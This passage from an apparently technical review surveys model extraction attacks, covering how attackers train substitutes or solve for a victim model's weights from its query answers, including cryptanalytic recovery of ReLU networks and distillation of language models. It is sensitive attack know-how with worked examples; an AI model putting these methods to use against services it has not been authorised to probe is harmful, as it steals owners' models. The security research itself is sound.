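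That conclusion depends partly on the experiment, because the attacker's images came from the victim's own training set, where the victim's labels should be almost identical to the true ones. Full probabilities did work somewhat better than top labels when the attacker had little task data and used very different inputs. The benefit was much larger in Lanzillotta and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, described earlier. With 100 classes instead of ten, the probabilities may have contained more information about which classes resemble one another.

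Returning only the five highest scores does little to hinder an attacker. In Jagielski and colleagues' largest experiment, this withheld 995 of the 1,000 probabilities. The larger substitute, trained on all the ImageNet images, lost 0.05 points of top-five accuracy and 0.39 points of top-five fidelity. The smaller one gained slightly on both. A good classifier gives most of its probability to a few classes, so most of the missing scores are close to zero.

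Attackers who receive probabilities can also soften them with a temperature $\tau$. In terms of the victim's logits, the softened probabilities are

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

For logits of 6, 2 and 0, the ordinary probabilities at $\tau = 1$ are about 98%, 2% and 0.2%. At $\tau = 4$, they become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but training now puts more weight on matching the victim's probabilities for the less likely classes. An attacker can apply the temperature without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At very high temperatures, training comes close to matching the logits themselves, with equal weight on every class.

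Softening helps most when the victim is very confident. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, a student trained without softening on the answers of three networks did no better than a student trained on the answers of one. The teachers gave the right answers such high probabilities that the differences between teachers hardly affected the student's training. With smaller, less confident teachers, adding networks helped even without softening ($\tau = 1$), although $\tau = 4$ still worked best. Softening also raised agreement by more than most of the image alterations did. Since it changes neither the images nor the number of queries, Stanton and colleagues take this as evidence that a shortage of teacher labels was not the main obstacle to fidelity.

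The most informative signal in these experiments was the victim's gradient, which describes how its output changes as each part of the input changes. Gradient matching trains the substitute to copy these slopes as well as the probabilities. If $v(x)$ is the victim's output and $s(x)$ the substitute's, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(v(x_i),s(x_i)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_x v(x_i)-\nabla_x s(x_i)\big\|^2$$

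The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the slopes count. Two models can give the same answer to one photograph and still respond differently when that photograph changes slightly, and the second term penalises that difference. In preliminary tests on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues found that gradient matching raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%, which removed about a third of the disagreements. The method requires a victim that returns gradients, which the researchers did not allow their own attackers to access. They gave no accuracy figures for gradient matching.

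### Learning a model instead of a task

In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have focused on choosing queries and neglected training. Most attacks train the substitute as if it were learning the task from scratch. The authors gave one such attack, ActiveThief, the victim's architecture, starting weights, training data and training settings. The copy still disagreed with its CIFAR-10 victim on nearly 6% of test images.

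Xiao and colleagues instead try to reproduce the victim's individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. Each neuron has its own boundary, where it switches on or off. They extend earlier theory from the first layer to later ones. According to that theory, a neuron in the copy can learn to match one in the victim if enough queries fall close to the victim neuron's boundary while a neuron in the copy is active. Their method, MEBooster, makes this more likely by starting the copy from an estimate of the victim's weights, making each layer up to five times wider so that more neurons can match, and training again at the end on all the queries together.

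The starting estimate uses a statistical identity. If the queries come from a distribution with density $p(x)$, and $F(x)$ is the victim's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)^{\top}\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x)\big] = A\,W_1$$

The left side contains only the victim's answers and the distribution of the queries. The right side is a mixture of the victim's first-layer weights $W_1$, with unknown coefficients $A$. Separating the mixture gives a rough estimate of those weights. For a small image classifier, the estimate was 16% closer to the true weights than random values were. The figure was 6% for a larger image classifier and less than 2% for text classifiers.

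The authors tested MEBooster with three existing attacks on six tasks. DFME and MAZE generated their inputs, and ActiveThief selected its inputs from public images or texts. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and attack | Victim's accuracy | Standard training | Wider network only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DFME | 90.13 | 87.18 / 91.35 | 90.18 / 97.92 | 90.13 / 98.99 |
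| CIFAR-10, ActiveThief | 90.13 | 82.13 / 83.54 | 86.29 / 87.34 | 86.44 / 87.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DFME | 89.88 | 57.68 / 58.63 | 87.75 / 92.66 | 88.44 / 94.32 |
| News topics, MAZE | 84.80 | 32.07 / 34.83 | 79.69 / 88.58 | 82.44 / 92.93 |
| Film reviews, ActiveThief | 72.47 | 64.84 / 84.80 | 64.37 / 85.85 | 64.47 / 86.89 |

*The last three columns give task accuracy / fidelity, in percent.*

The 98.99% fidelity in the first row is far above what Stanton and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-100, though CIFAR-10 is an easier task. Based on calculations from the published scores, the ordinary DFME copy repeated between 42% and 71% of its victim's errors, and the improved copy between 90% and 95%. Learning-based extraction can therefore copy most of a victim's mistakes on ordinary images, at least for a network of this size.

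One attack that generated its own queries used up to 50 million of them. ActiveThief used only 50,000 public images against the same victim, and even the full method raised ActiveThief's fidelity to just 87.86%. Xiao and colleagues found that generated queries matched more of the victim's neurons than natural images did, but the attacks with generated queries also used about a thousand times as many, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of query from the effect of the number.

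Widening the network produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10, but Stanton and colleagues found that doubling a student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by only 2 or 3 points. Xiao and colleagues found that a wider copy beat both a deeper one and a group of separate models that used similar amounts of memory.

Their largest reported gain, 58.10 points, comes from the news classifier, where the standard attack had almost failed, reaching only 34.83% fidelity on a four-class task. Starting from the estimated weights by itself raised fidelity to 85.62%, although those weights were barely closer to the victim's than random ones. Much of the improvement probably came from fixing a training run that had gone wrong.

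The results also give limited support to the idea that learning a task and learning a model are different aims. Accuracy rose along with fidelity in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and attack, as expected when substitutes start out much less accurate than their victims. (One of the 17 is doubtful, because the paper reports 69.31% accuracy and 90.23% fidelity for a copy of a 94.30%-accurate house-number classifier, and these figures cannot all be true of the same test set.) The two aims diverged only when the copy was already about as accurate as the victim. On CIFAR-10, the widened DFME copy had matched its victim's accuracy, and the remaining steps added a point of fidelity but no accuracy. On film reviews, the full method made the ActiveThief copy more faithful but slightly less accurate.

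### Choosing when to stop

During training, an attacker saves several versions of the substitute, then usually tests each one on held-out examples and keeps the best. This test measures fidelity if the labels on those examples come from the victim, and accuracy if they are the true labels.

Suppose the victim is wrong on 5% of inputs in a two-class task. An early version of the substitute copies a fifth of these errors and corrects the rest, but makes new errors on 2% of inputs. A later version copies four-fifths of the victim's errors and makes new errors on 1% of inputs.

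| Version | New errors | Copied errors | Corrected errors | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 1% | 4% | 97% | 94% |
| Late | 1% | 4% | 1% | 95% | 98% |

An attacker who has only the victim's labels to test with will keep the late version without noticing that the early one is more accurate. Testing with true labels would lead them to keep the early version instead.

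Real training could produce this pattern because gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones. If the victim's errors are irregular, the substitute will learn them late, so an attacker who wants accuracy should stop training earlier than one who wants fidelity. Stanton and colleagues did not report test accuracy for their longest training runs, so the size of the conflict in practice is unknown.

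The choice of held-out inputs matters as much as the choice of labels. If the inputs come from the victim's training set, the victim will label nearly all of them correctly, so tests of accuracy and fidelity will give almost the same result. If the inputs are new to the victim and it is 95% accurate, it will get only about 50 in every 1,000 wrong. An attacker who wants to check whether the copy reproduces those errors needs a large test set, as well as true labels to identify them.

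While the substitute is much worse than the victim, either true labels or the victim's labels can show which version of it is better. Suppose the victim in Nguyen and colleagues' example is 95% accurate. By the bounds given earlier, the 51.43% version then has a fidelity between 46% and 56%, and the 74.10% version between 69% and 79%, so the more accurate version also has higher fidelity. The victim's answers to a few hundred real images would be enough to identify it, but in data-free extraction the attacker has no real images to test on.

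The table below summarises which goal each choice favours.

| Choice | Favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries near the boundary, or unusual inputs | Fidelity | Inferred from where copies disagree |
| The victim's own training images | Accuracy | Split-data experiment |
| Fresh images from the same task | Fidelity | Split-data experiment |
| Random pixels or unrelated images | Neither, on ordinary test images | One set of experiments on CIFAR-100 |
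| Generated inputs that cause disagreement | Both, while the substitute is poor | Several attacks, with millions of queries |
| Unlabelled task data | Accuracy in principle; both in practice so far | Rotation loss and MixMatch |
| True labels in training | Accuracy | Mixed-label formula and distillation experiments |
| Softened probabilities | Mainly fidelity | Small gains on CIFAR-100 |
| The victim's gradients | Fidelity | Preliminary test; accuracy not reported |
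| Wider substitute, started near the victim | Both, then fidelity alone | Three attacks on six tasks |
| Selecting a version with true labels | Accuracy | Follows from the definitions |
| Selecting a version with the victim's labels | Fidelity | Follows from the definitions |

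## Does the conflict disappear when the victim's parameters are solved for directly?

Solving directly for the victim's parameters settles the conflict between accuracy and fidelity in favour of fidelity but does not remove it. If the solution is perfect, the copy gives the victim's answer on every input, so it has the same accuracy and makes the same errors.

An attacker who trains a substitute can push it towards the truth, for example by mixing in true labels. An attacker who solves equations for the victim's parameters can't do this, because each equation describes what the victim computes. Suppose the victim gives a photograph of a wolf a 90% probability of being a dog. The attacker needs that 90% to find the victim's parameters, and would get the wrong ones by correcting it.

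The queries need not resemble the task's inputs either, because any input for which the victim returns a number yields an equation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes its results as "independent of any utility" of the victim. The deeper networks in its tests were trained on random data, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), so there was no real task for the copies to be good at.

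### Logistic regression

The simplest victim to solve for is a two-class logistic regression. It multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a bias $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Tramèr and colleagues rearrange the formula so that each answer becomes a linear equation:

$$w\cdot x+b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right side, called the log-odds, contains only the probability that the victim returned. The attacker has $d$ weights and one bias to find, so it needs $d+1$ queries, as long as none duplicates information from the others.

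Take a victim with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. It has two inputs, so three queries are enough:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

*The probabilities are shown to three decimals, but the log-odds come from the unrounded values.*

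Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The calculation works the same way whether the victim is right 99% of the time or 60% of the time. It also takes three queries no matter how many records the victim was trained on.

If the service rounds its answers to two decimals, it returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The log-odds become 0.490, 2.442 and −0.490, and the solution is $w_1 = 1.953$, $w_2 = -0.979$ and $b = 0.490$. All three are about 2% too small in magnitude. Shrinking them all by the same proportion would change the copy's confidence but none of its labels, so rounding reduces fidelity only slightly. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the copy and the victim disagree on about 4 labels in every 10,000.

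Rounding causes larger errors when the victim is confident. A rounded probability of 0.50 can stand for log-odds between −0.02 and 0.02, but 0.99 can stand for log-odds between 4.18 and 5.29. If the service returns 1.00, the log-odds are infinite and the equation is useless.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on each of their two-class data sets. With $d+1$ queries, at most 113, every copy agreed with its victim on all test records and on all inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space. The copy's probabilities differed from the victim's by less than one part in a billion. In a separate test on classifiers with more classes, rounding the victim's probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than training on labels alone.

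Some services also explain their predictions by returning the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, a single query reveals them.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear and no formula solves them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for parameters that reproduced the victim's probabilities, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a model. For a multiclass logistic regression, the search is sure to approach parameters that fit all the victim's answers. One such victim had 530 parameters, and 530 queries produced a copy that matched it on every tested input.

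A search for a neural network's parameters can get stuck on a poor solution. For networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 54,100 queries to reach complete agreement with the victim on tested inputs. Their method for neural networks is a form of learning, though it relies on knowing the victim's architecture and collecting many more answers than unknown parameters.

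### How kinks reveal a network's weights

Jagielski and colleagues found a way to calculate the weights of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which they call a two-layer network because they also count the output layer. Each unit is off when its input is negative and on when its input is positive, so the network's output is made of flat pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches.

Suppose one hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The unit adds $6x_1 - 3x_2 + 1.5$ to the output when it is on and nothing when it is off. Where it switches on, the slope of the output therefore changes by 6 along $x_1$ and by −3 along $x_2$. The other units contribute the same slope on both sides of the kink, so they cancel when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other.

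The ratio of 6 to −3 equals the ratio of 2 to −1, so the attacker knows the unit's weights up to a common multiplier, whose size doesn't matter. The bias follows from the location of the kink, where the unit's total input is zero.

The sign is harder to find. A unit computing $\text{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$ would produce the same change of slope in the same place, but it would be on where the first unit is off. To tell them apart, the attacker raises and lowers this unit's input while holding the other units steady, and sees which change affects the output. For this to work, the network must have more inputs than hidden units. Once the attacker knows the whole hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

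Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The victims returned their logits as 64-bit numbers. The table gives average agreement on 10,000 test images. The last column is for a later version of the attack, described below.

| Victim's parameters | Solving alone | Solving, then learning the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 100% | |
| 25,000 | 100% | |
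| 50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | | 99.31% |

Solving alone took about 150,000 queries for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. The copies with 100,000 parameters disagreed with their victims on an average of 2 images in 10,000, far fewer than most learned copies do.

### Repairing a faulty solution

The errors came from measuring the slopes. About one measurement in 10,000 was badly wrong, and each of these spoiled one weight. One bad weight among thousands would do little damage by itself, but the attacker also uses it to calculate the unit's bias.

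In the example above, the unit switches at the point (0.25, 1), because $2 \times 0.25 - 1 + 0.5 = 0$. If the attacker measures the first weight as 3 instead of 2, the bias must be 0.25 for the total to be zero there. The unit's input is then wrong by 0.25 even when $x_1$ is zero and the wrong weight has no effect, so every prediction that uses the unit is affected.

Jagielski and colleagues' hybrid method keeps the recovered first-layer weights and trains the output layer and a correction to the biases to match the victim's answers. In one case this raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. They describe that victim, which had 128 hidden units, as the worst case from their earlier tests. It must not be one of the networks averaged in the table, because a digit-reading network of that size has about 100,000 parameters, and the five such networks in the table could not average 99.98% if one of them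 scored 80%.

At 99.75% fidelity, the copy's accuracy is within 0.25 percentage points of the victim's, by the bounds given earlier. The researchers report only fidelity for these copies.

In this repair step, the attacker again chooses between accuracy and fidelity by training the remaining parameters on either true labels or the victim's answers.

An attacker who recovers the victim's parameters perfectly could still make the same choice, but any gain in accuracy would then lower fidelity by the same amount. Suppose the victim is 95% accurate. If the attacker trains the copy on true labels until it corrects a fifth of the victim's errors without adding new ones, the copy is 96% accurate and agrees with the victim on 99% of inputs.

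A faulty solution without such a repair usually loses both accuracy and fidelity, because most of its new disagreements with the victim fall on inputs that the victim gets right. Foerster and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 units. Reversing the sign of one unit in the second layer lowered the network's accuracy on test images.

### When the victim returns only labels

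A label gives an inequality instead of an equation. If the victim in the logistic regression example labels the input (1, 0) positive, the attacker learns only that $w_1 + b$ is greater than zero.

Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers recovers equations by searching between a positive and a negative input for the point where the label changes, which satisfies $w\cdot x + b = 0$. But each search takes many queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. When they instead trained a copy on labels for inputs near the copy's own decision boundary, it reached over 99% agreement with the victim using 827 queries.

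Labels also don't determine the overall scale of the parameters. A victim with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 gives the same labels everywhere as one with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, although the second is more confident. A label-only copy can therefore have perfect fidelity and still give different confidence scores from the victim's.

For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues could only train on the labels. With an average of 108,200 queries per network, the copies matched their victims on 99.16% of test records and 98.24% of evenly drawn inputs. The paper prints these figures as error rates, evidently by mistake. This is learning-based extraction, so the attacker has all the choices about queries and training discussed in the previous section.

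### When the attacker assumes the wrong kind of model

Equation solving works only if the attacker knows which equations to write down. Suppose the victim's log-odds are really

$$2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 - 3x_1x_2$$

but the attacker believes the victim is an ordinary logistic regression. The last term is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those three queries return the same probabilities as before. They give the same solution, and it fits all three answers exactly. At (1, 1), though, the copy gives a probability of 82% and the victim gives 18%.

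A fourth query at (1, 1) would expose the mistake, but no choice of two weights and a bias fits all four answers. The attacker can then only look for the closest fit, which depends on the queries and on how the attacker measures closeness.

A copy that uses a different kind of model from the victim can be more accurate than the victim. If the true boundary is the straight line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$, and the extra term is the victim's mistake, the copy from the first three queries is right everywhere and therefore disagrees with the victim wherever the victim is wrong. An attacker who wants accuracy should choose the kind of model that suits the task, while one who wants fidelity has to choose the kind the victim uses.

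Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying several kinds of model and checking each copy against answers not used to build it. They did this with victim models they had trained on Amazon's service. The documentation left out some of Amazon's input processing, so they guessed the missing steps and tested their guesses. Their final copies agreed with the victims on every tested input, and the most expensive took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

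### Decision trees and missing branches

A decision tree divides its inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same answer. Small changes to an input usually leave the answer unchanged, so an attacker has no slopes to measure and no useful equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead recovered trees by finding the edges of each leaf.

Their attack treats each combination of label and confidence as an identifier for a leaf. In one of their examples, the tree uses an object's size and colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50, then changes only the size and finds that the identifier changes at 40 and 60. Changing only the colour shows which colours belong to the same leaf. Each new identifier reveals another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way.

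The attack can miss a split if the leaves on either side have the same label and confidence. A second version reduces this problem by leaving some features out of its queries. The service stopped at the first split that needed a missing feature and returned the result for that point in the tree, so the attacker could work down from the top.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete queries | Partial queries |
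|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Steak preferences | 193 | 28 | 92.45 / 86.40 | 100 / 100 |
| Social survey | 159 | 113 | 99.98 / 99.61 | 100 / 99.65 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20 / 100 | 99.70 / 100 |

*The last two columns give agreement on test records / agreement on evenly drawn inputs, in percent.*

With partial queries, the copy of the social-survey tree agreed with its victim on every test record but disagreed on 0.35% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. It was wrong about at least one part of the tree that no test record reached. This error would not matter to a thief who expects only ordinary records, but it means the copy is not functionally equivalent to the victim.

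The spam tree had the opposite problem. With complete queries, its copy agreed with the victim on every uniformly random input tested but on only 87.20% of test emails. Real emails probably occupy a small part of the feature space that random inputs rarely reach. The tree was up to 29 questions deep. If every question halved the remaining space, a leaf at that depth would cover about one part in 500 million, and 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss it. Testing on both kinds of input catches more missing branches than testing on either alone, but it still can't prove that a copy is complete.

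### Deeper networks

Jagielski and colleagues gave several reasons why their attack would not work on networks with more hidden layers. The attacker would not know which layer caused a given kink. Units beyond the first layer receive the outputs of other units, so the attacker can't set their inputs directly. Small errors in the first layer would also cause larger ones in the next.

Carlini and colleagues overcame these problems for small networks by treating extraction as codebreaking. They recovered a network's weights much as cryptanalysts recover a cipher's secret key, by choosing inputs and studying how the outputs differ. They found the first layer by looking for kinks that gave consistent weights, since kinks from deeper layers gave results that looked random. They then used the recovered layer to calculate the second layer's inputs, and repeated the process.

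A numerical error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in 10,000 in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues therefore refined each recovered layer before moving to the next.

They measured success by how closely the copy's numerical output matched the victim's. Two models $f$ and $\hat f$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

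$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-\hat f(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

If $\delta$ is zero and the label depends on whether the output exceeds a threshold, the copy and the victim can assign different labels only to inputs where the victim's output is within $\varepsilon$ of that threshold.

Worst-case output error is a stricter test than label agreement. On a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues had a worst-case output error of about 34, compared with about 0.00000004 for the new attack. The older attack had still matched 99.98% of labels on digit-reading networks of about the same size.

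The new attack required the attacker to know the architecture, send any numbers as inputs, and receive the victim's raw output. The victim also had to use ReLU units and 64-bit arithmetic. Finding the signs of the units could take time that grew exponentially with the width of a layer.

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a much faster way to find the signs. They tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, but gave the attack the rest of the weight information in advance. Foerster and colleagues combined this method with Carlini and colleagues' method for finding the weights and ran the full attack on networks trained on standard image sets. Finding the signs was no longer the main difficulty, since it took as little as 0.002% of the time in larger models, and finding the weights took nearly all the rest.

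Later researchers have relaxed some of the other assumptions. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), attacks now exist for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and for networks with units other than ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues had believed that their attack would not work on networks with any unit whose output was not made of straight pieces.

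Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the number and width of the layers. They guess a layer's width and run part of the attack. If the guess is three units too large, the weight lists recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. If the guess is correct or too small, these zeros don't appear. A second test, based on finding the signs, separates the correct width from smaller ones. They recovered complete networks this way, but still needed the victim's raw outputs and fully connected ReLU layers.

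### Deeper networks from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't see the kinks in the network's output. But the decision boundary of a ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker can work out a unit's weights by finding many of the bends it causes. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2025 and said its running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network.

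*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that this does not hold for every network. A unit that is almost always on causes almost no bends, so the attacker can't measure its weights, but ignoring it makes the copy noticeably wrong. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes recovering the missing weights from their effect on the next layer.

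In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used that technique in what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on deep networks trained on real data. Earlier researchers had tested the sign-finding step on trained networks only with access to the networks' internal values. Their one complete attack was on a network with artificially constructed weights.

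The older sign method followed the decision boundary away from a bend until another unit switched, and needed between 100 and 1,000 bends to decide each sign. Ito and colleagues instead compare two directions the attacker has already measured, those of the boundary on either side of each bend. With about 50 bends per unit, they correctly recovered 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the boundary's directions and claims to recover all the signs exactly in polynomial time.

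Ito and colleagues' complete attack worked on smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on digits or clothing photographs. The copies matched their victims on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't show how many of the victims' mistakes on real images the copies repeated. The attack also missed units that were never or rarely on. A unit that is never on makes no difference, but one that is on for a few inputs can change the answer for those inputs, so missing it can prevent strict functional equivalence.

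The table compares the sizes of the networks that researchers have recovered in full, or nearly so.

| Attack | What the victim returned | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, hybrid | Raw scores | One hidden layer, 400,000 parameters | 99.31% agreement on test digits |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | Two hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | Output error below one in a trillion |
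| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | Three hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | Output error of about one in 10 million |
| Foerster and colleagues | Raw output | Two hidden layers, 16,721 parameters, trained on digits | Recovered in 98 minutes |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | Four or six hidden layers of 16 units | Over 98% agreement on random inputs |

These networks are tiny compared with production models. The classifier trained on Instagram images, which Jagielski and colleagues copied by learning, has 193 million parameters. That is nearly 500 times as many as the largest network in the table and over 11,000 times as many as the largest with more than one hidden layer. None of the attacks described here has recovered all the parameters of a model that size.

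Besides being limited by size, most of these attacks need inputs that differ by minute amounts and a victim that computes with high precision. But an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels of brightness per colour, and many services round their answers. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small area of an image, were still an open problem in August 2026. An attacker who wants to copy a production image classifier therefore still has to train a substitute and choose between accuracy and fidelity.

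## Does the conflict hold for language models?

When a question has one right answer, accuracy and fidelity conflict for a language model just as they do for a classifier. If the victim outputs 56 for 28 times 4, a substitute can't both match that answer and be correct. But language models mostly write longer text, where two correct answers may share hardly any words. Many requests, such as one for a poem, have no right answer, so accuracy doesn't apply to them. For longer text, fidelity depends on what the substitute has to match.

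### What has to match

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can therefore compare two models by their final answers, their wording, their token probabilities or their reasoning steps.

If only the final answer has to match, the gap between fidelity and accuracy still can't exceed the victim's error rate. If the wording has to match too, the gap can be much larger. Let $q$ be the share of questions that both models answer correctly in different words, and let $c$ count only the wrong answers that match in wording. With $k$ for corrected errors, as before,

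$$F - A_S = c - k - q$$

If a substitute and its victim are always right but never use the same words, the substitute has 100% accuracy and 0% fidelity. The two goals still don't conflict, because the substitute could adopt the victim's wording and still be right.

Language models also usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a victim can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. A perfect copy of its probabilities would agree with it only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A substitute that always gave the victim's more common answer would agree with it 70% of the time and always be right, beating the perfect copy on both fidelity and accuracy. If the victim were right only 30% of the time, that substitute would still agree with it 70% of the time but would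 always be wrong. Accuracy and fidelity therefore conflict on questions where the victim's usual answer is wrong, and much less where the victim is only occasionally wrong.

Comparing token probabilities avoids this randomness, but it can also mislead. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how a student can improve its score by repeating itself, because after several repetitions both models assign high probability to further repetition. During training on mathematics problems, the share of the student's answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured difference between student and teacher by a factor of 63. The student matched the teacher more closely without becoming better at mathematics.

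The teacher's probabilities can also favor wrong answers. On some tasks in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teachers gave a solution with a wrong answer a higher probability than one with a right answer more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this rate by only a few percentage points. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that if the teacher misses part of the task, a student can keep getting better at imitating the teacher while its error on the real task stops falling.

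### Accuracy and agreement in small language models

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured student models' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher. The students came from the Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had up to 14 billion. The 19 tasks were six sets of mathematics problems, eight of commonsense questions and five of free-text instructions.

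They compared three methods of distillation:

- Sequence-level distillation trains the student on the teacher's written answer $y_T$ to each prompt $x$, by minimising $-\log P_S(y_T \mid x)$, where $P_S$ is the student's probability.
- Reverse-KL distillation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T)$, which penalises the student for text that the teacher considers unlikely.
- Generalized knowledge distillation also compares probabilities, but half of the training text comes from the student itself.

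An attacker who receives only text can use only the first method, because the other two need the teacher's token probabilities. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen students on the mathematics problems. Their 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.4%.

| Student's parameters | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Trained on teacher's text | Best of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
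| 1.5 billion | 67.5% | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| 3 billion | 71.5% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| 7 billion | 77.8% | 77.2% | 78.0% |

Ramesh and colleagues summarise the gains as up to about 10% for small students and about 1.3% for 7-billion-parameter models. A 1-billion-parameter LLaMA student had the largest gain on a single task, 22 points. The 7-billion-parameter student had little to gain in mathematics because a perfect copy of its teacher would have been only 1.5 points more accurate than the student already was.

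Some failures also don't show up in averages. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four choices per question, reverse-KL distillation from a 3-billion-parameter teacher cut one student's score from 63.9% to 16.7%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the student had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

On most tasks, the researchers found only weak correlations between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher. On two sets of mathematics problems, MultiArith and SVAMP, the correlation was clearly negative, at −0.63 and −0.37. The researchers suggest that effective students depart from their teachers instead of mimicking them.

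Ramesh and colleagues' figures don't support this interpretation. "Performance" in these correlations seems to mean the gain from distillation, not accuracy. In mathematics, they report a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size. Larger students were more accurate, so a negative correlation makes sense for gains but not for accuracy.

The MultiArith scores support the same conclusion. After sequence-level distillation, the smallest LLaMA student was 73.2% accurate and its teacher was 94.5% accurate, so they could agree on at most 78.7% of problems. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen students were at least 96.5% accurate and their teacher was 96.2% accurate, so they had to agree on at least 92.7%. More accurate students must generally have agreed more with their teachers on this task, which makes a correlation of −0.63 between agreement and accuracy very unlikely.

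A negative correlation between agreement and gains is much less surprising. Small students gain the most because they start out worst, and they still agree with their teachers the least. The correlation is not evidence about whether a particular student would benefit from copying its teacher more closely.

The smallest Qwen student is a better test. Distillation from the 14-billion-parameter teacher raised its agreement with that teacher on MultiArith from 73.7% to 84.7%. Its accuracy rose from 76.2% to between 86.2% and 91.2%, depending on the method. This fits the rule that accuracy and fidelity rise together when the victim is better than its substitute.

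### Measuring whether two models reason alike

Ramesh and colleagues also wanted to know whether students solved problems the same way as their teachers. They measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Researchers developed it to compare machine translations with human ones.

Distillation raised the score slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen student went from 0.47 to 0.51. The correlation between BLEU and students' gains was close to zero on most mathematics tasks, so Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer ability without transferring the teacher's reasoning.

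Three of their own examples show why BLEU is a poor basis for that conclusion:

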